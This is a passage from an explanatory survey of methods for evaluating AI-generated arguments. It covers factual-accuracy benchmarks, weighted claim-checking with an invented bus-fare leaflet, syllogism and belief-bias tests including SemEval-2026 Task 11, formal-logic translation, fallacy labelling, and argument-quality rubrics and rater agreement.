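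Another common test is SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 short factual questions. Google DeepMind (2025) reported a rise from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page, from a research organisation that runs the test itself, shows how much scores can depend on a model's willingness to guess. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions, so it could not have got more than 18% right, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined only 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI began telling models that wrong guesses would not be penalised, and the average share of questions they declined fell from 15% to under 1%.

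Google's own scoring method instead takes the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Suppose Model A attempts 400 of the 1,000 questions and gets 320 right, while Model B attempts all of them and gets 450 right. Model B answers more of the full set correctly, 45% to Model A's 32%. On Google's method, Model A scores 2 × 0.32 × 0.80 / (0.32 + 0.80), or about 46%, slightly higher than Model B's 45%.

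A wrong answer also doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge. *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026) found that leading models have stored nearly all the facts they were tested on but often fail to recall them.

None of these tests requires the model to write an argument. When a model argues, it chooses its own claims instead of answering set questions, so it can keep to what it knows or cite a figure because it suits the argument. Its accuracy can also change with its instructions, as it did in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. A high benchmark score shows that a model can get facts right, but measuring how often it does so while arguing requires checking the claims in its arguments.

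### Nine true claims and one that matters

The ten claims below come from an invented leaflet whose conclusion is that the town will lose no fare income if it halves the bus fare. Each weight is one reader's estimate of how much the conclusion depends on that claim.

| Claim | Checker's score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A bus ticket costs $2 | 95 | 0.1 |
| The buses sell 500,000 tickets a year | 95 | 0 |
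| Fares bring in $1 million a year | 95 | 0 |
| The council is considering a $1 fare | 95 | 0 |
| Someone who buys two tickets a day spends $4 | 95 | 0 |
| Just over half of the residents want the cut | 95 | 0 |
| The town can afford measures that cost under $500,000 a year | 95 | 0 |
| The council tried a $1 fare last May | 95 | 0.2 |
| The buses sold more tickets in May than in April | 95 | 0 |
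| Ticket sales doubled during the trial | 10 | 0.7 |

Only the last claim is false, but the leaflet's argument depends on it. With the true increase of a quarter, income would have fallen by more than a third.

The plain average of the scores is 86.5, and the share of claims above 50 is 90%. Both figures suggest a reliable leaflet. The weighted score multiplies each claim's score a<sub>i</sub> by its weight w<sub>i</sub>:

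weighted accuracy = Σ w<sub>i</sub>a<sub>i</sub> / Σ w<sub>i</sub> = 0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × 95 + 0.1 × 95 = 35.5.

A writer could raise the share of accurate claims to 95% by adding ten more true statements about buses. The weighted score would stay at 35.5, because the conclusion doesn't depend on any of them.

Wanner and colleagues tested this problem by having GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions and then falsify the most important piece of information in each answer, for example by changing Geronimo's tribe from Apache to Sioux. On questions with a single correct answer, this lowered the average FActScore only from 82.6% to 76.6%. When they scored only the claims that GPT-4o had labelled vital, the average fell from 72.8% to 48.7%.

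They also tried a stricter rule, which flags an answer if any vital claim lacks support. It suits arguments like the leaflet's, where the conclusion needs every main premise. The rule flagged 90% of the falsified answers, but also 45% of the originals. Some of the flagged originals may have contained real errors, since they were GPT-4o's uncorrected first drafts, but a rule that flags nearly half of ordinary answers is hard to use on its own.

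Someone has to choose the weights, and the score depends on that choice. If another reader gave the false claim a weight of 0.4 and spread the other 0.6 over true claims, the leaflet would score 61 and look passable. Wanner and colleagues leave open where the weights should come from. *MAD-Fact* (2025) weights a claim by how often several strong models mention it when they answer the same question. That may work for an encyclopedia entry, but it suits arguments poorly. Other models would be unlikely to mention that sales doubled, because it isn't true, so the claim the leaflet's argument most depends on might get hardly any weight.

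Unlike ordinary answers, arguments have a conclusion, so a checker can weight each claim by removing it and estimating how much support the conclusion loses. This works for the leaflet, but it fails when an argument gives two independent reasons that are each sufficient. Removing either one leaves the conclusion fully supported, so both would get a weight of zero.

### What claim-checking leaves out

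If the leaflet's writer corrected the false figure and argued only that the trial shows a lower fare sells more tickets, the leaflet would get full marks even if it didn't mention the closed bridge. Misleading people with true statements is called paltering, and a method that checks only what a text contains can't detect it. In the experiment by Wanner and colleagues, deleting the most important information from answers to single-answer questions barely changed the average FActScore, which went from 82.6% to 82.8%.

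To catch omissions, a checker needs a list of facts the text should have included. Jafari and colleagues build one from documents that a search returns. A language model gives each fact two ratings from 1 to 5, one for how relevant it is to the question and one for how central it is to the topic. They rescale the ratings to between 0 and 1 and combine them into an importance score. The text's recall is the total importance of the facts it covers, divided by the total importance of all facts on the list. Suppose the list for the corrected leaflet has three facts: sales rose by a quarter (importance 1), the bridge was closed (0.75), and just over half of the residents want the cut (0.25). The leaflet covers the first and third, so its recall is 1.25 / 2, or 62.5%.

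On one varied set of writing tasks, each of the six models that Jafari and colleagues tested covered less than 9% of the listed facts, counting every fact equally. These were small or older models, and the lists themselves partly explain the low scores. Wanner and colleagues point out that an answer on a broad topic can score well on such a measure only if it happens to match the documents the list was drawn from. For an argument, people can also dispute what belongs on the list, as supporters and opponents of the fare cut would over what a fair leaflet has to mention.

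Checkers discard value judgements early in the process. If the leaflet's main premise were that everyone deserves cheap transport, a checker would discard it and score only the remaining factual claims. The argument might then score 100% on the basis of its least important part.

No one can yet look up whether a forecast is true. A checker may rate the sentence "an economist predicts 600,000 ticket sales" as fully accurate after confirming that the economist made the prediction, even if the prediction is a poor one. Waiting a year would show whether it came true, but that would be too late for the council's vote.

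A checker that finds the evidence on a contested question evenly divided might reasonably give a claim a score of 50, which *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* counts as inaccurate. The paper's cut-off also can't distinguish presenting a disputed finding as settled from getting a simple fact wrong.

Finally, the checking model may make the same mistakes as the arguing model. GPT-4o extracted and rated the claims, and it was also one of the persuaders. If two versions of a model learned the same falsehood from the same web pages, one may rate the other's false claim as true. Web search reduces this risk, but the checker still selects which pages to rely on. There is some reassurance in the fact that human fact-checkers agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's ratings of its own messages. But a correlation would not show whether GPT-4o rated all of them slightly too high for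 accuracy.

Even a modest bias towards related models would distort a comparison. Suppose two models each make false claims 20% of the time, and the checker is related to one of them. It misses 10% of the unrelated model's false claims and 40% of the related model's. If it never rejects a true claim, it will report error rates of 18% and 12%, so the related model will appear to make false claims a third less often. Researchers could test for this by having people check a sample of messages from every model in the comparison.

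## Measuring whether a conclusion follows from its premises

An argument can pass a fact-check on every claim and still reach a conclusion that doesn't follow. Researchers test for this in three main ways. They give models short arguments whose validity logicians have already settled, translate arguments into symbols that a computer can check, or label arguments with the names of known fallacies.

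### A syllogism and its counterexample

Most tests with known answers use syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion that relate three categories to one another. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give this example:

- All flowers need water.
- Roses need water.
- Therefore, roses are flowers.

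The third sentence doesn't follow from the other two, but this is easy to miss because all three are true. Writing them in symbols keeps their truth from distracting us. Let F(x) mean "x is a flower", R(x) "x is a rose" and W(x) "x needs water". The sign ∀x means "for every x", and the arrow means "if ... then".

- ∀x (F(x) → W(x))
- ∀x (R(x) → W(x))
- Therefore, ∀x (R(x) → F(x))

As with the trial argument, a single counterexample is enough to show that this argument is invalid. Imagine a world containing only a tulip and a rose. Both need water, but only the tulip is a flower. No such rose exists, but the premises don't rule it out. The same pattern can also lead from true premises to a false conclusion: all insects need oxygen, mice need oxygen, therefore mice are insects.

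Test writers can check a standard syllogism against a short table of valid patterns instead of searching for a counterexample every time. Each of the syllogism's three sentences takes one of four forms (all, no, some, some are not), and there are four ways to arrange the categories, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 patterns. Only 24 of them are valid (Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues, 2026, *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*). Nine of the 24 are valid only if we assume that the categories have members, an assumption that causes problems later.

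### Crossing validity with believability

Belief bias is the tendency to call an argument valid because its conclusion is believable. To isolate it, test writers need both valid and invalid arguments, with believable and unbelievable conclusions for each, as in these examples from Poddar and colleagues.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. So robins have feathers. | All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. So whales walk. |
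| Invalid | All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. So mice are insects. |

A model that classifies arguments only by whether the conclusion is true will get the robin and mouse arguments right and the whale and rose arguments wrong, while one that uses only logical form will do equally well on all four. A natural measure of belief bias is therefore the difference in accuracy between arguments where logic and belief agree and arguments where they conflict.

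Poddar and colleagues gave 14 models 160 syllogisms. Forty were originals, and the rest were variants with nonsense words, swapped premises, or both. Twelve of the models did better when a conclusion's validity matched its believability than when the two conflicted, and the average gap was 10.8 percentage points. The strongest models had almost no gap. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 99.6% of the arguments correctly and had a gap of 0.9 points, while the small Llama 3.2 3B had a gap of 46.9 points.

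Much of that average probably has nothing to do with belief. The researchers counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, which left the test lopsided: 64 of the 82 arguments where logic and belief agreed were invalid, but only 20 of the 78 where they conflicted. A model that answered "invalid" every time would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, a gap of 52 points. More generally, a model whose answers ignore believability would have an expected gap of

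0.524 × (share of invalid arguments rejected − share of valid arguments accepted).

Llama 3.2 3B came close to always answering "invalid". It accepted only 16% of the valid arguments and rejected about 98% of the invalid ones, which alone would produce 43 points of its 47-point gap. Across all 14 models, the published accuracy figures imply that leaning towards one answer explains about 7 of the 10.8 points, leaving about 4 for belief bias. The same correction reverses the apparent bias of Gemma 3 27B, whose gap of −13.7 suggested a preference for unbelievable conclusions. It accepted 93% of the valid arguments and rejected only about 46% of the invalid ones, which alone would produce a gap of about −25, so it favoured believable conclusions by about 11 points.

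Poddar and colleagues also found that models' answers matched the believability labels only 56% of the time, and concluded that models are poor at judging plausibility. This doesn't follow, because the models were asked about validity. A model that judged validity perfectly would match those labels on 82 of the 160 arguments, or 51%.

### Validity and plausibility inside the model

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, used a measure that doesn't have this problem. They compared valid arguments only with other valid arguments, and invalid ones only with other invalid ones, so that a lean towards either answer cancels out:

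content effect = ½ × [(accuracy on valid believable − accuracy on valid unbelievable) + (accuracy on invalid unbelievable − accuracy on invalid believable)].

The 1,280 syllogisms covered all 64 possible pairs of premises and used familiar categories such as labradors, dogs and canines. When Qwen2.5-32B had to answer immediately, it correctly judged 100% of the valid arguments with believable conclusions but only 61% of those with unbelievable ones. It correctly judged 98% of the invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions but only 68% of those with believable ones. The content effect, which is the average of these two gaps, was therefore about 35 points. It fell to about 10 points when the model reasoned step by step before answering, and for Qwen3-14B it fell from 21 points to 1.

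The researchers then looked for the source of the confusion inside the models. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. The researchers subtracted the average activations just before answers of "invalid" from the average just before answers of "valid". The result is a direction in the space of activations, which they treated as the model's representation of validity. They found a direction for plausibility in the same way, using single statements that the model judged true or false.

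In the layers that mattered most, the validity and plausibility directions had a cosine similarity of roughly 0.5 to 0.64, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The validity direction had a similarity of between −0.17 and 0.13 with two comparison directions, one for whether a request is harmless and one for whether a word names a broader category than another. Across combinations of model and prompt, the content effect tended to be larger when the validity and plausibility directions were more similar.

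Similarity alone wouldn't show that one affects the other, so Bertolazzi and colleagues added or subtracted the plausibility direction while a model judged validity. This often reversed the model's verdict, and the validity direction could likewise reverse verdicts about whether statements were true. To try to separate validity from plausibility, they subtracted the average activations during the plausibility task from those during the validity task, multiplied the difference by 1.5, and added it to the model's activations at a single layer.

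| Model | Content effect before | Content effect after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.8 | 7.2 | 81.6% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 21.3 | 4.3 | 86.5% | 96.7% |

The intervention reduced the confusion, but in Qwen2.5-32B it mainly changed which arguments the model got wrong and hardly changed the number of mistakes. The researchers also selected the layer that gave the best results, so the benefit might be smaller on new material. The overlap between the two directions can't fully explain belief bias, because step-by-step reasoning sharply reduced the content effect without making the directions significantly less alike.

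Step-by-step reasoning does not always help either. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the bias often remained, with apparently logical steps leading to the believable answer. That experiment capped each response at 512 tokens (words or parts of words), which is short by the standards of current reasoning models and may account for some of the difference.

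*BIS Reasoning 1.0* (Nguyen, Tachibana and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5-nano correctly judged 98.8% of 5,000 Japanese syllogisms at its medium reasoning setting and 69.2% at its lowest. But every syllogism in the test is valid and has an unbelievable conclusion, so a model that called every syllogism valid would score 100%. The result suggests that more reasoning makes models less likely to reject valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. It doesn't show whether more reasoning also makes them less likely to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

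### The SemEval-2026 competition

SemEval, a yearly series of competitions for language-processing systems, devoted one of its 2026 tasks to separating logical form from content. Entrants judged syllogisms in English and eleven other languages, sometimes with irrelevant premises mixed in. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), the English dataset had 960 syllogisms balanced across the four combinations of validity and believability, which avoids the imbalance described above.

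Good systems have largely overcome belief bias on syllogisms. At least nine of the 35 entries on the basic English task got every answer right. Muhamad and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash, with no special method, answered about 98% of the questions correctly. In *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026) compared the entries with simulated systems that made mistakes at random, and found that only four entries had a content effect too large to be chance.

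In *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026) trained a comparatively small model on syllogisms that a program generated from rules, and got perfect scores on two of the four tasks. This is a narrow achievement, because a system can succeed on such a test without being able to judge any other kind of argument.

The competition's ranking formula also exaggerated tiny differences. It divided accuracy by 1 + ln(1 + content effect), with both in percentage points. The English test had only 191 items, so one team's single mistake produced a content effect of about 1 and lowered its score from 100 to 58. Another team made four mistakes but scored 96, because its mistakes happened to be spread almost evenly over the four groups. Kartáč and colleagues calculated that an unbiased system with 98% accuracy would on average score less than half as much as a perfect one.

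The answer keys had problems too. Kartáč and colleagues examined their system's 21 errors on 500 training items and judged only two to be clear mistakes by the system. They attributed ten to wrong labels and nine to differences between Aristotle's logic and modern logic. One mislabelled item was the argument that every animal is flightless and every bird is an animal, so there are no birds that are not flightless. This is valid but was labelled invalid, which is the kind of mistake the competition was meant to detect.

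Muhamad and colleagues present the following argument as an example of a model misled by plausibility:

- No bikes are cars.
- All bikes are vehicles.
- Therefore, some vehicles are bikes.

Gemini 3 Flash called the argument valid, but the answer key marked it invalid. The model's answer was defensible because the second premise alone guarantees the conclusion if bikes exist, and Kartáč and colleagues report that the organisers had confirmed that entrants should assume categories have members. The argument matches none of the 24 valid patterns only because "bikes" appears in both premises and the conclusion, which a standard syllogism doesn't allow. A perfect score on this test therefore partly measures agreement with the organisers' conventions.

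### Translating prose into formal logic

Real arguments aren't labelled valid or invalid, but a computer can check whether one is valid if someone first translates it into a formal language. Language models can now do much of this translation. The procedure has four steps.

1. Find the conclusion and the premises in the text, and drop everything else.
2. Choose a symbol for each property or relation, and use it consistently.
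3. Write each sentence as a formula.
4. Give the formulas to a theorem prover, which searches for a proof of the conclusion from the premises.

A proof checker does a simpler job than a prover. It takes a proof that someone has already written and verifies each step.

To formalize the budget argument from the bus-fare example, let x range over the measures the council could take, let L(x) mean that x costs less than $500,000 a year and A(x) that the town can afford it, and let h be halving the fare. The premises are ∀x (L(x) → A(x)) and L(h). A prover substitutes h for x in the first premise to get L(h) → A(h), then uses L(h) to conclude A(h). It can't have belief bias because it uses only the logical form of the premises, not what they say about bus fares.

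In the system that Kartáč and colleagues entered at SemEval, a small language model, Qwen3 4B, translated each sentence into a formula, and a theorem prover, Prover9, checked whether the conclusion followed. On the team's own validation set, the system was right 95.8% of the time, compared with 84.2% when the same language model judged the arguments directly, and the content effect fell from 14.7 points to 2.3. When the team kept the formulas but had the language model check them instead of Prover9, accuracy dropped to 79.2%, so this small model was much better at translating than at reasoning. When the model had to write directly in Prover9's own format instead of the more common LaTeX, 18% of the formulas had syntax errors.

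A prover checks only the formulas it receives, and those may not match the text. In one of the team's errors, the premises were about computers, tablets and electronic devices, and the conclusion was that some electronic devices are not computers. The language model turned "not a computer" into a new property, "noncomputer", instead of the negation of "computer". Nothing in the formulas connected the two, so Prover9 found no proof and the system rejected a valid argument. Muhamad and colleagues describe a similar failure in French, where one item used "chien" for both "dog" and "canine", so the premise that every dog is a canine became the statement that every dog is a dog.

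Translating an argument into formal logic can also make a bad argument look valid. Suppose someone writes, "Cheap buses break down often, and from Monday our buses will be cheap, so they will break down often." The first "cheap" means cheap to buy, and the second means cheap to ride. If the translator gives both the same symbol, a theorem prover will accept the argument.

Some sentences have no single correct translation. In one SemEval item, the first premise was "It is not true that any flower is a plant", the second was that all roses are flowers, and the conclusion was that some roses are not plants. If the first premise means that no flowers are plants, the argument is valid (assuming roses exist). If it means that not every flower is a plant, the argument is invalid, because the exceptions might all be tulips.

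These examples are all one or two lines long, and a translator has more chances to make mistakes in longer prose. Some researchers therefore skip the formulas and ask a model judge whether each step of a text is justified. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) compared such a judge with human verdicts on 2,598 responses to questions that required several steps of reasoning. The judge agreed with people 97.3% of the time on whether every step was justified, and it found a faulty step 2.2 percentage points too often. The study checked separately whether the steps together established the final answer, since they can all be justified and still not be enough to prove it. The level of agreement is encouraging, though answers to set questions usually spell out their steps more fully than a leaflet or a speech does.

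### Unstated premises

Even a perfect translation leaves the problem of unstated premises. In its original form, the popularity argument is invalid: every resident wants the fare halved, so the town can afford to halve it. Adding the premise "If every resident wants the fare halved, the town can afford to halve it" makes the argument valid, because its conclusion must then be true if both premises are.

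Any argument with premises P<sub>1</sub> to P<sub>n</sub> and conclusion C becomes valid with the added premise "if P<sub>1</sub> and ... and P<sub>n</sub>, then C". Whether an argument is judged valid therefore depends on what the person or model reconstructing it chooses to add. The table shows four ways to complete the trial argument, whose premise is that ticket sales rose in the month of the $1 fare and whose conclusion is that a lower fare sells more tickets.

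| Added premise | Verdict | Where the weakness lies |
|---|---|---|
| None | Invalid | In the inference |
| If sales rose in the trial month, a lower fare sells more tickets | Valid | In the added premise, which just restates the inference |
| Sales rise in a trial month only when the lower price has raised them | Valid | In the added premise, which is doubtful |
| When sales rise in a trial month, the lower price is usually the reason | Invalid, but inductively strong | In treating May as a normal month despite the closed bridge |

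Almost all ordinary prose relies on things that readers already know, so a checker who refuses to add unstated premises would find nearly every argument invalid and learn little about any of them. A checker who adds whatever is needed would find none invalid. The disputed argument about bikes raises the same problem, because it is valid only if the reader supplies the premise that bikes exist.

A figure such as "30% of this model's arguments are invalid" therefore means little without the rule used to add unstated premises. One reasonable rule is to add only premises that the intended audience would accept without being told. Researchers could then have two people reconstruct each argument independently, and report how often the two verdicts agree. Instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict, they could also write down the weakest premise that would make the argument valid and ask a fact-checker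 how likely it is to be true. For the trial argument, the fact-checker would need to find out what else happened in May.

### Labelling fallacies

In fallacy labelling, an annotator or a model checks an argument for fallacies, such as a slippery slope or a false dilemma, without using formulas.

The best-known fallacy datasets consist mostly of examples written to fit a chosen label. LOGIC, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2022, drew largely on teaching material such as online quizzes, where each example illustrates one fallacy. For CoCoLoFa, which Min-Hsuan Yeh and colleagues released in 2024, crowd workers wrote comments on news articles with help from a language model, and many of the comments had to commit a particular fallacy. These methods produce many examples whose intended label is known, but someone who sets out to write a slippery slope argument will probably write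 a more obvious one than someone trying to win an argument.

A model that scores well on such a dataset can also be wrong about most of the arguments it flags when fallacies are rare. Suppose a model catches 90% of fallacious arguments and wrongly flags 10% of the others. On a test where half the arguments are fallacious, 90% of its flags are correct. Among 1,000 newspaper comments of which 50 are fallacious, it will correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag 95, so only about a third of its flags are correct.

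Agreement between annotators needs similar care. Suppose two people each flag 20 of the same 100 arguments, and they give the same verdict on 84. That sounds good, but they would agree on 68 by chance, since 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

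Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In this example, the two annotators flagged 28 different arguments between them, but they both flagged only 12 of those.

Some disagreement between annotators is unavoidable, because whether an argument commits an informal fallacy depends on facts outside the text. An annotator who knows about the closed bridge will label the trial argument *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, while one who doesn't may think it uses evidence sensibly. More training won't resolve this disagreement unless the annotators also learn about the bridge.

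An argument with no fallacy label may still have a conclusion that doesn't follow, because many bad inferences have no name. Labels can help a writer revise a draft, since "you have ignored other causes" is more useful than "invalid". But the share of arguments that contain a fallacy is a poor substitute for checking the inferences when measuring validity.

### When validity is the wrong standard

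A validity test can catch mistakes in deductive arguments that a general impression of quality would miss. People make such arguments especially about rules, budgets and the law. Validity is the wrong thing to measure in inductive arguments, which only claim to make their conclusions likely. Many philosophers and psychologists object to measuring validity at all, on the grounds that most everyday arguments are inductive.

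Formal validity can also differ from ordinary judgement when no probabilities are involved. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) collects inferences that are valid in standard logic but that most people would reject, as well as invalid ones that most people would accept. An example of the first kind is inferring from a duty to be truthful that we have a duty either to be truthful or to lie. An example of the second is "You may have cake or fruit, therefore you may have cake".

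The researchers tested seven models on 200 such arguments. Four were open-weight reasoning models, which produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and three were not trained to do this. The reasoning models were almost always right when logic and ordinary judgement agreed, but they tended to follow textbook logic when the two conflicted. Some of the other models came closer to ordinary judgement in those cases. Asking the reasoning models to use everyday standards helped only partly. A reasoning model may therefore be a good judge of validity but a poor judge of whether a normal reader should accept an argument. The labels for ordinary judgement came from the researchers and the literature on these patterns, not from a survey of the public, so some are open to dispute.

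One alternative is to measure defeasible reasoning, in which a conclusion is reasonable for now but may have to be withdrawn. In the trial argument, a rise in sales is a reason to think that the lower fare worked, until somebody mentions the bridge. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) presents a test that generates general rules about invented things, so that a model can't rely on what it already knows. The test reveals new facts one at a time and calculates after each one whether the conclusion still stands.

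GPT-5.1 answered 72.5% of the questions correctly on average across the test's categories, and Llama 3.1 8B answered 46.2% correctly. Nearly all of the nine models were more accurate with facts that supported their current answer than with facts that defeated it. Several identified that a new fact weakened the conclusion but did not change their answer. Sadhu and colleagues call this confirmation bias, though a tendency to answer "yes" could produce part of the gap. The answer key is as reliable as in a syllogism test, but it exists only because the program wrote all the rules, whereas nobody has a complete list of the exceptions to a real-world rule such as "lower fares sell more tickets".

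Another way to test an argument in real prose is to question it and judge the replies. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert had nine models respond to 200 moral dilemmas that have no agreed answer. A model judge identified the type of argument in each response, such as an argument from consequences, and asked the model that wrote it the standard questions for that type. For the trial argument, one question would be whether anything else could have raised sales in May. Two model judges then scored whether the replies were believable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion.

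The two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed. How good that is depends on how often defences failed. If each judge had marked half the defences as failed at random, they would have agreed 50% of the time, but if each had marked one in twenty as failed at random, they would have agreed 90.5% of the time. Both judges were also among the nine models tested, so they sometimes scored their own replies.

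Researchers can also ask judges to rate inductive strength directly, although judges who start from different beliefs will give different ratings. Giving them all the same starting assumptions removes some of this variation. If every judge assumes an 80% chance that lower fares sell more tickets, and is told that the bridge was closed, anyone who rates the trial argument's conclusion at 95% is either making a mistake or assuming something about closed bridges that the others don't. The judges can then debate that assumption, which is easier to settle than whether the argument is "logical".

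## How ratings and rubrics mix the three standards

Many evaluations ask a person or a model judge to read an argument and score it, instead of using opinion experiments, claim checks or theorem provers. The scoring guide, or rubric, often lists several criteria. Whether the scores measure several properties depends on how the rubric defines the criteria and whether raters can judge each one without letting the others sway them.

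### Cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness

The most widely used rubric for argument quality comes from a survey of argumentation theory that Henning Wachsmuth and colleagues published in 2017. Lauscher, Ng and colleagues (2020), in *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic*, used it to build a collection of 5,285 scored texts from question-and-answer sites, debate forums and restaurant reviews. Linguists and crowd workers rated each text from 1 to 5 for overall quality and for three dimensions:

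- Cogency: the premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it.
- Effectiveness: the way the argument is put has persuasive power. This covers clarity, arrangement, tone, emotional appeal and the author's credibility.
- Reasonableness: the argument helps to settle the debate. This covers whether the audience would accept it and whether it answers objections.

None of these is the same as factual accuracy or logical validity. Cogency comes closest, but it covers both the premises and the inference. A rater might score three of the bus-fare arguments as follows.

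| Argument | Acceptable premises | Sufficient support | Cogency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Doubling | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Trial | 5 | 1 | 3 |

The doubling and trial arguments both get a cogency score of 3, but for different reasons. The doubling argument needs a correct sales forecast, and the trial argument needs evidence that the closed bridge didn't cause the rise. Someone revising either argument couldn't tell from the score what to fix.

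Even the two component questions differ from truth and validity. A premise is acceptable if it is worth believing, and a rater who doesn't look it up may accept a widely believed falsehood. Support can be sufficient without guaranteeing the conclusion, so sufficiency is closer to inductive strength than to validity. Effectiveness is a form of rated persuasiveness, since nobody measures whether the text changed anyone's mind. Reasonableness is also defined by acceptability, relevance and sufficiency, applied to the argument's place in the wider debate, and this overlap alone would make it correlate with cogency.

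The 2017 scheme also divides the dimensions into 15 finer aspects, which do separate acceptable premises from sufficient support. But the linguists who worked with Lauscher and colleagues had trouble telling the 15 apart, so the team kept them only as questions to guide the raters.

One text from their pilot study shows how differently people can use the remaining scores. It defended censorship, probably as a joke, on the grounds that if everyone agreed with "Our Leader" there would be no need for firing squads. Two linguists gave it 4 for cogency, but one gave it 1 for effectiveness and the other, who thought the irony worked, gave it 5. A third gave it 2 for everything. We can't tell from the scores whether the text was equally poor in every respect or the third linguist formed one overall opinion and used it for all four scores.

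### How distinct the dimensions are in practice

Lauscher and colleagues compared the linguists' average scores with the crowd workers' using Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as Cohen's kappa. For cogency, alpha was 0.42 on question-and-answer posts but only 0.14 on debate posts. Agreement on the other dimensions was similar, with no alpha above 0.21 on debate posts. The two groups therefore disagreed about as much over which arguments were logical as over which were effective.

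Scores on every dimension also correlated with the number of characters in the text, at between 0.34 and 0.44 for every type of text. Longer arguments may be better, since they have room for more reasons. But anything that raises every score at once will make the scores correlate with one another, even if raters can tell the dimensions apart.

In more recent ratings of chatbot replies, scores for different criteria overlap far more. For HelpSteer2, a public collection from 2024, people scored replies on several criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) report in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* that its scores for correctness and overall helpfulness have a correlation of 0.94. Some of this correlation must be real, because a wrong answer is usually unhelpful. But with a correlation this high, few replies can have been rated as correct but unhelpful, or as mostly helpful but wrong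 on a point of fact.

Model judges reproduce human judgements of logic, rhetoric and contribution to debate only moderately well. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* tested 12 open-weight models on pairs of arguments that crowd workers had already compared on these three dimensions. The best, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, produced rankings that correlated with the human rankings at 0.474, 0.476 and 0.469 respectively. On individual pairs, where the options were the first argument, the second or a tie, it matched the human choice about logic 53% of the time. Always choosing the first argument would have matched 48%. The paper also reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, but random guessing scores about 0.29 by the same calculation when it should score about 0, so the kappa figures are hard to interpret.

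These were not the strongest models available in 2026, and only one crowd worker had compared each pair, so nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed. The three correlations are notably similar. This could be because the model judges logic and rhetoric equally well, or because both it and the crowd workers ranked arguments by a general impression of quality. Telling the models which finer aspects to consider made little difference: Llama's average correlation rose from 0.44 to 0.47, and that of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 0.46 to 0.44.

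To find out, researchers could correlate the model's ranking for logic with the human ranking for rhetoric. If that correlation were also about 0.47, asking about logic instead of rhetoric would have made no difference.

### What one overall preference hides

In many evaluations, raters only pick the better text and don't rate each dimension separately. Suppose two raters score every property of two arguments out of ten and agree on every score.

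| | Convincing | Accurate | Valid | First rater's total | Second rater's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget argument | 6 | 10 | 10 | 7.2 | 8.8 |
| Doubling argument | 9 | 5 | 10 | 8.3 | 7.2 |

The first rater gives the three properties weights of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the second gives them 30%, 50% and 20%. They agree about the properties of both arguments but prefer different ones. Someone who sees only their preferences can't tell whether the raters assessed the properties differently or weighted them differently. If most raters are like the first, the doubling argument will win, and the result won't show that its main premise is false.

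When people decide whether to recommend an argument, they seem to give somewhat more weight to how well it is argued than to how well its premises support the conclusion. Lauscher and colleagues took a model trained to predict whether people would recommend a short argument to a friend and applied it to their own collection. On debate posts, its predictions had a correlation of 0.38 with effectiveness and 0.27 with cogency. On question-and-answer posts, the correlations were 0.43 and 0.37.

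Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, studied the same problem in chatbot replies. One group of crowd workers gave each of 900 texts an overall score, and another group checked the texts for ten kinds of error. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, while factual errors and misstatements of the user's material lowered it much less. The overall score tracked the errors more closely when people checked for errors before giving it.

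### Assertive wording and unnoticed errors

A separate accuracy score would solve this problem if raters could judge accuracy independently of style. Hosking and colleagues tested this by giving five models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or assertively. Crowd workers marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a sample. These are the shares of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

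| Style instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

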